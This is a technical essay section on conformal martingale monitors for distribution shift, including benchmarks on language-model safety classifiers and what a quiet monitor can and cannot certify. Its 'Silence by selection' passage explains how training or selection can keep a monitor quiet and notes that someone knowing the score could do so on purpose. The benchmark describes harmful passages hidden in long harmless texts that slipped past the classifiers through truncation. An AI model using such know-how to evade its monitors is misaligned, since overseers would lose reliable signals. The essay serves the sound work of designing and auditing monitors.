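WATCH, the scheme of Prinster and colleagues, uses a second martingale to find out why the main one has raised an alarm. The main martingale tracks the prediction errors. The second ranks each input by its distance to the nearest earlier input, without using the label. If both detect a change, WATCH reports a covariate shift too extreme for the model to adapt to. If only the main martingale detects one, WATCH reports a concept shift. Prinster and colleagues argue that the lack of an alarm from the second martingale "suggests that no covariate shift is present". On their medical data, the two martingales, averaged over 200 runs, followed the expected pattern for a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift.

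This diagnosis can be wrong because the nearest-neighbour distance has a blind spot too. It measures how far an input is from familiar ones, but not which familiar inputs it resembles. Suppose a courier serves two towns with the same layout, and the reference data cover both equally densely. Forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 minutes in the first town and 15 minutes in the second. Deliveries are at first split equally between the towns, and then all go to the second.

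This is a pure covariate shift, but the distribution of the distance to the nearest reference address does not change, so the input monitor, which uses this distance as its fixed score, has no expected gain. The errors become larger on average, and a gambler making the best possible bets on them would reach a wealth of 100 after about 32 deliveries. WATCH would then report a concept shift. Its operator might retrain the model to learn a new relation between addresses and delivery times, although the old one still holds.

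Such exact symmetry is artificial, but the same error can occur if the distances change so little that the input monitor is slow to detect the change. WATCH also starts reweighting its old scores only when the input monitor detects a change, so if that monitor misses a covariate shift, the main martingale cannot adapt to it. A monitor that ranked the addresses by town would avoid the error in this example.

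### Comparing samples instead of scores

Other methods compare samples of old and new data without first choosing a one-dimensional score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a kernel test on a classifier's internal vectors, which can react to shifts that leave the distribution of the classifier's scores unchanged. In theory, the test statistic is zero only if the old and new vectors have the same distribution, but the test cannot detect changes in anything the vectors omit, such as the true labels.

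*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compares a window of old data with a window of recent data by training two classifiers to guess which window a data point comes from. One receives only the input, and the other also receives the label. The first classifier's success measures how much P(x) has changed. The second's additional success measures the change in P(y | x), and in theory is exactly zero if P(y | x) has not changed. In the courier's traffic-light example, ideal classifiers and equally large windows would give 0 on the first measure and 0.22 nats on the second, out of a possible 0.69.

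In principle, every shift makes at least one of the two measures nonzero, but in practice they miss any change that the two classifiers fail to learn. Oda finds that weak classifiers underestimate the change.

Oda tested this *two-axis monitor* on simulated streams of 20,000 points with a change in the middle. Two kinds of stream contained a concept shift: in STAGGER the rule behind the labels changed, and in SEA only a threshold did. Others contained a pure covariate shift or no change. The comparison included ADWIN and Page–Hinkley, which follow a model's errors, and a method in the style of D3, which tries to tell old inputs from new ones:

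| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay when detected (data points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% in SEA | 56 to 5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| D3 style, inputs only | 0% | all concept shifts | 1,000 |
| WATCH, Oda's version | 20% | 60% in SEA | 34 to 5,506 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | none | 500 to 1,650 |

WATCH was much faster than the two-axis monitor when the change was strong. It needed 34 to 51 points in STAGGER, whereas the two-axis monitor has to wait until its window contains enough new data. But WATCH missed three of five changes in SEA and needed 821 and 5,506 points for the other two. Its diagnosis was correct for every change it detected, so the mistake in the example with two towns did not occur in these streams.

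The figures for WATCH come from a few runs of Oda's own implementation, and they cannot show whether the missed changes were invisible to its score or only hard to detect. The two-axis monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. Its basic version repeats an ordinary test after every block of data and has no guarantee for continuous monitoring. A betting version has that guarantee for the classifiers it actually uses, but took 20% longer.

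The two-axis monitor can also report that old and new data are *incomparable*, which happens when their inputs barely overlap and there are almost no inputs at which to compare the old and new labels. Hallberg Szabadváry's move to (20, 10) would be such a case. The monitor would detect the new inputs easily, but it could not confirm that the relation between inputs and labels had stayed the same.

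## What may be claimed when the monitor stays quiet?

An alarm from a conformal martingale is good evidence that the data have changed, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that they have not, because the betting strategy may not suit the change or the nonconformity scores may not reflect it.

### What papers announce and what their tests examine

Shaer and colleagues propose a test for "arbitrary distribution shifts". Formally, they test whether a one-dimensional score has the same distribution as in the reference data. They justify this by noting that, with a fixed score, any shift in the scores implies a shift in the raw data. This is true, and it is why an alarm can be taken as evidence that the data have shifted. Concluding from a quiet monitor that the data have not shifted would require the converse, that any shift in the data implies a shift in the scores, which does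 not follow.

Their detection guarantee is even narrower, because it covers only changes that move the average rank of the scores by more than the error band.

Prinster and colleagues' WATCH ranks prediction errors, typically absolute ones, and the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour, and it uses only linear bets. It cannot detect a changepoint that leaves the distributions of these errors and distances unchanged. Prinster and colleagues nevertheless describe its weighted martingales as a foundation for monitoring "any unexpected changepoints in the data distribution". They are more careful in the appendix, where they say that a failure of coverage disturbs the p-values and so creates a "possibility for detection".

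Once WATCH has started to reweight its old scores, its main martingale tests whether the inputs have shifted by the estimated amount while the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. A quiet martingale then means that the estimated shift accounts for the scores, and no longer suggests that the data are unchanged.

The false-alarm guarantees in both papers hold as stated. Shaer and colleagues point out that theirs extends to the raw data, since unchanged data produce unchanged scores. Prinster and colleagues explain that once reweighting begins, WATCH compares all new points with the same old ones, so its guarantee also assumes that the old scores represent their source perfectly. The only question is what the absence of an alarm shows, which is easy to overstate. Even Hallberg Szabadváry, whose experiments show the opposite, describes conformal monitoring as machinery that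 "certifies that the data distribution has not changed".

### A benchmark with safety classifiers

A high detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Leong tested monitors on four safety classifiers, which estimate the probability that a prompt to a language model is harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. Leong ran 20 streams for each combination of classifier, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, for a total of 800.

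In 694 of the 800 streams (86.8%), the first alarm came after the change and the matching stream without a change produced no alarm. In the other 106, an alarm came before the change, on the matching stream, or both. Every shifted stream had an alarm, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes.

This figure comes from a detector that compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, not from a conformal martingale. The detector used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, which is the largest gap between two samples' distribution functions. Its threshold came from 50 streams without a change.

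Leong says that the benchmark measures whether a monitor detects a constructed change in the score distribution, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them differently. One kind of shift placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text in 200 of the 300 cases. The monitor also raised alarms on streams with this kind of shift.

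Leong also tried a martingale based on conformal p-values, without proving a long-run guarantee for it. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of stable streams, but it missed many real changes. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic of one classifier, Llama Guard, the martingale detected the change in 13% of streams, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor.

### How much a silence is worth

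Bayes' rule shows how much an operator should learn from a silence:

odds of a shift after the silence = odds before · P(silence | shift) / P(silence | no shift)

Suppose the operator of Llama Guard thinks there is a 10% chance that shifted prompts have risen to 20% of the traffic. If false alarms are rare, the operator should lower that 10% to about 0.3% when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor stays quiet, but only to about 9% when the martingale does. An invisible shift does not change the probability that the monitor stays quiet, so the operator's estimate should stay at 10% however long the monitor runs.

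### Four claims

An operator might draw any of four conclusions from a quiet martingale. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it needs besides a quiet martingale |
|---|---|
| There is no evidence of change in this score. | Nothing. Ruling out a change of a given size also takes enough power to detect it. |
| Coverage of prediction sets built on this score is holding. | Independent data, enough power to detect a relevant loss of coverage, and recent labels |
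| The data have not changed. | Evidence about everything that the score ignores |
| The system is still safe. | A definition of harm, recent outcomes, and evidence that the system was safe before |

The claim about coverage is sound for an invisible shift, because prediction sets built on the monitor's own score keep their coverage. But coverage can fall if the scores change too little for the monitor to detect. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the monitor uses an error band around 2,000 reference scores. The mean score can rise by up to 0.11 standard deviations without giving the gambler an expected gain, and a rise of that size lowers the coverage of 90% sets to 88%. With 100 reference scores, the mean can rise by up to 0.49 standard deviations, and coverage can fall to 79%.

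The labels must also be recent. If a payment company learns about fraud only after 180 days, a monitor that uses these labels can be quiet today because payments were normal half a year ago.

Coverage can hold even when the data have changed completely. When the simulated data moved to (20, 10), the forecaster's intervals remained valid. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry writes that the forecaster's belief about the data was wrong only in respects "irrelevant to her predictions". The forecaster could have claimed that coverage was holding, but not that the data were unchanged.

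In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots*, Hallberg Szabadváry splits the KL divergence between two sources into a detectable part, which is the divergence between their score distributions, and a hidden part. For the move to (20, 10), all the divergence is hidden. A quiet martingale can at most show that the detectable part is small. The hidden part has no upper limit, so an operator who wants to claim that the data are unchanged should specify what has not changed, such as the mix of districts and hours, and monitor it separately.

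Safety needs separate evidence, because a system may already be unsafe before the data change, and a change in the data can be harmless. When matched letters replaced the handwritten digits, the monitor raised no alarm, but the classifier misread every letter because it could answer only with a digit. Anyone who took the lack of an alarm to mean that the data were unchanged or that the system still worked would have been wrong.

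Testing a chosen loss directly, as in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, comes closer to supporting a claim about safety, but it requires observed outcomes. Estimating accuracy without labels does not solve this problem. Solozobov discusses a common open-source method that estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. The method works as long as these probabilities are calibrated, but a concept shift can destroy the calibration, and the method then typically overestimates accuracy.

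### Silence by selection

How strongly a quiet monitor counts as evidence against a shift also depends on how the operator chose it. Suppose a shift has occurred, and each of 20 independent monitors had a 90% chance of detecting it. A monitor picked in advance would be quiet with probability 10%, but the probability that at least one of the 20 is quiet is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the operator looks at all 20 and reports a quiet one, that report is almost as likely with the shift as without it, so it is very weak evidence that no shift has occurred.

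Training can select much more strongly for features that keep the monitor quiet. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* does this to help models work in new conditions. Models often rely on cues that will not last, such as the colour of a table. If the training data are kept in the order they were collected, such cues may vary slightly over time, and a conformal martingale can detect this variation in the features that a network computes from its inputs. The method therefore trains the network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the martingale's average wealth. Ranks change in jumps, so the method uses a smoothed version that training can adjust gradually. The network should learn features that no longer reveal the variation, and so stop relying on the unstable cue.

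In one experiment, a simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations to place a block in a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after every 100 demonstrations. The martingale rose quickly on the camera images and on the features of an ordinary network, but not on the features of a network trained with the penalty. In a test with stronger colour changes, the ordinary network did much worse, while the other remained reliable.

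A second experiment used red and green images of digits, with the digits from 0 to 4 as one class and the rest as the other. The colour matched the label in 90% of cases in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half, and 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and failed the test. The new method did about as well as an established one that requires knowing when the training data changed.

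A third experiment, with only two numbers as input, has less clear results. The main text reports test accuracy close to the best possible 75%, but an appendix gives 63% for what appear to be the same settings, and between 51% and 72% across all settings.

The robot's surroundings changed twice during training, but the martingale stayed quiet because the training penalised its wealth. This was useful for learning, but it was not evidence that the surroundings had stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that the learned features may hide changes only from the detector used in training, and that they may hide the changes in the training data but not later ones.

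In one of its counterexamples, the bowls in the training data are always bluish and the tables greenish, though the shades vary slightly. If a network recognises bowls by their blue colour, the martingale can indicate that these data are stable. If the colours are later swapped, the network mistakes the table for the bowl.

Someone who knows the score could also keep the monitor quiet on purpose. An independent check therefore needs a score that was not used in the training or selection.

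### What a monitoring report should state

To interpret the absence of an alarm, readers need to know the nonconformity score, the reference data, the betting function, the smallest change in the score that the monitor can detect, and any known shifts that leave the score unchanged. They also need to know how old the latest labels are and whether anyone chose or trained the system to keep the monitor quiet.

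In Leong's tests, the performance of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor depended heavily on the reference data. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless prompts from a mixture of sources. Setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. In another test, where 30% of the prompts were shifted, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. Leong had earlier reported that a betting test detected such weak shifts better, but withdrew the claim after giving both methods the same reference information.

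The choice of bet matters just as much. In one simulation, Leong used a martingale that responded only to unusually low scores, while the shifted prompts raised the scores. It failed to reach a detection rate of 80% even when 30% of the prompts were shifted. Readers could not have worked out why from a report that mentioned only "a conformal martingale".

A report can state the smallest detectable change as Leong does for the same simulation, by giving the smallest share of shifted prompts that each method detects with a probability of at least 80%, together with the delay. That share was 20% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor, with a delay of about 365 prompts, and 4% for a method that accumulates small deviations over time, with a delay of about 930. These figures apply to one classifier and one kind of shift, so a report should also give the corresponding change in the score.

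Known invisible shifts follow from what the score ignores and which data points share a score. Where possible, the report should add the worst loss that each could hide. For a courier whose signed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the main entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | Signed error of a fixed forecast, in minutes; the latest labels are from yesterday |
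| Reference data | 2,000 deliveries from January to March, from all districts |
| Bet | Linear bets on the average rank, with a 95% error band; alarm at a wealth of 100; probability of ever raising a false alarm at most 6% |
| Smallest detectable change | No detection of changes in the mean error below 1.1 minutes; a change of 5 minutes takes about 70 deliveries at best |
| Shifts that leave the score unchanged | More distant customers, if the forecast stays correct and the errors keep their spread; electric vans instead of diesel ones; late vans in the north and early ones in the south, if the errors keep their sizes and both areas receive equally many deliveries in random order |
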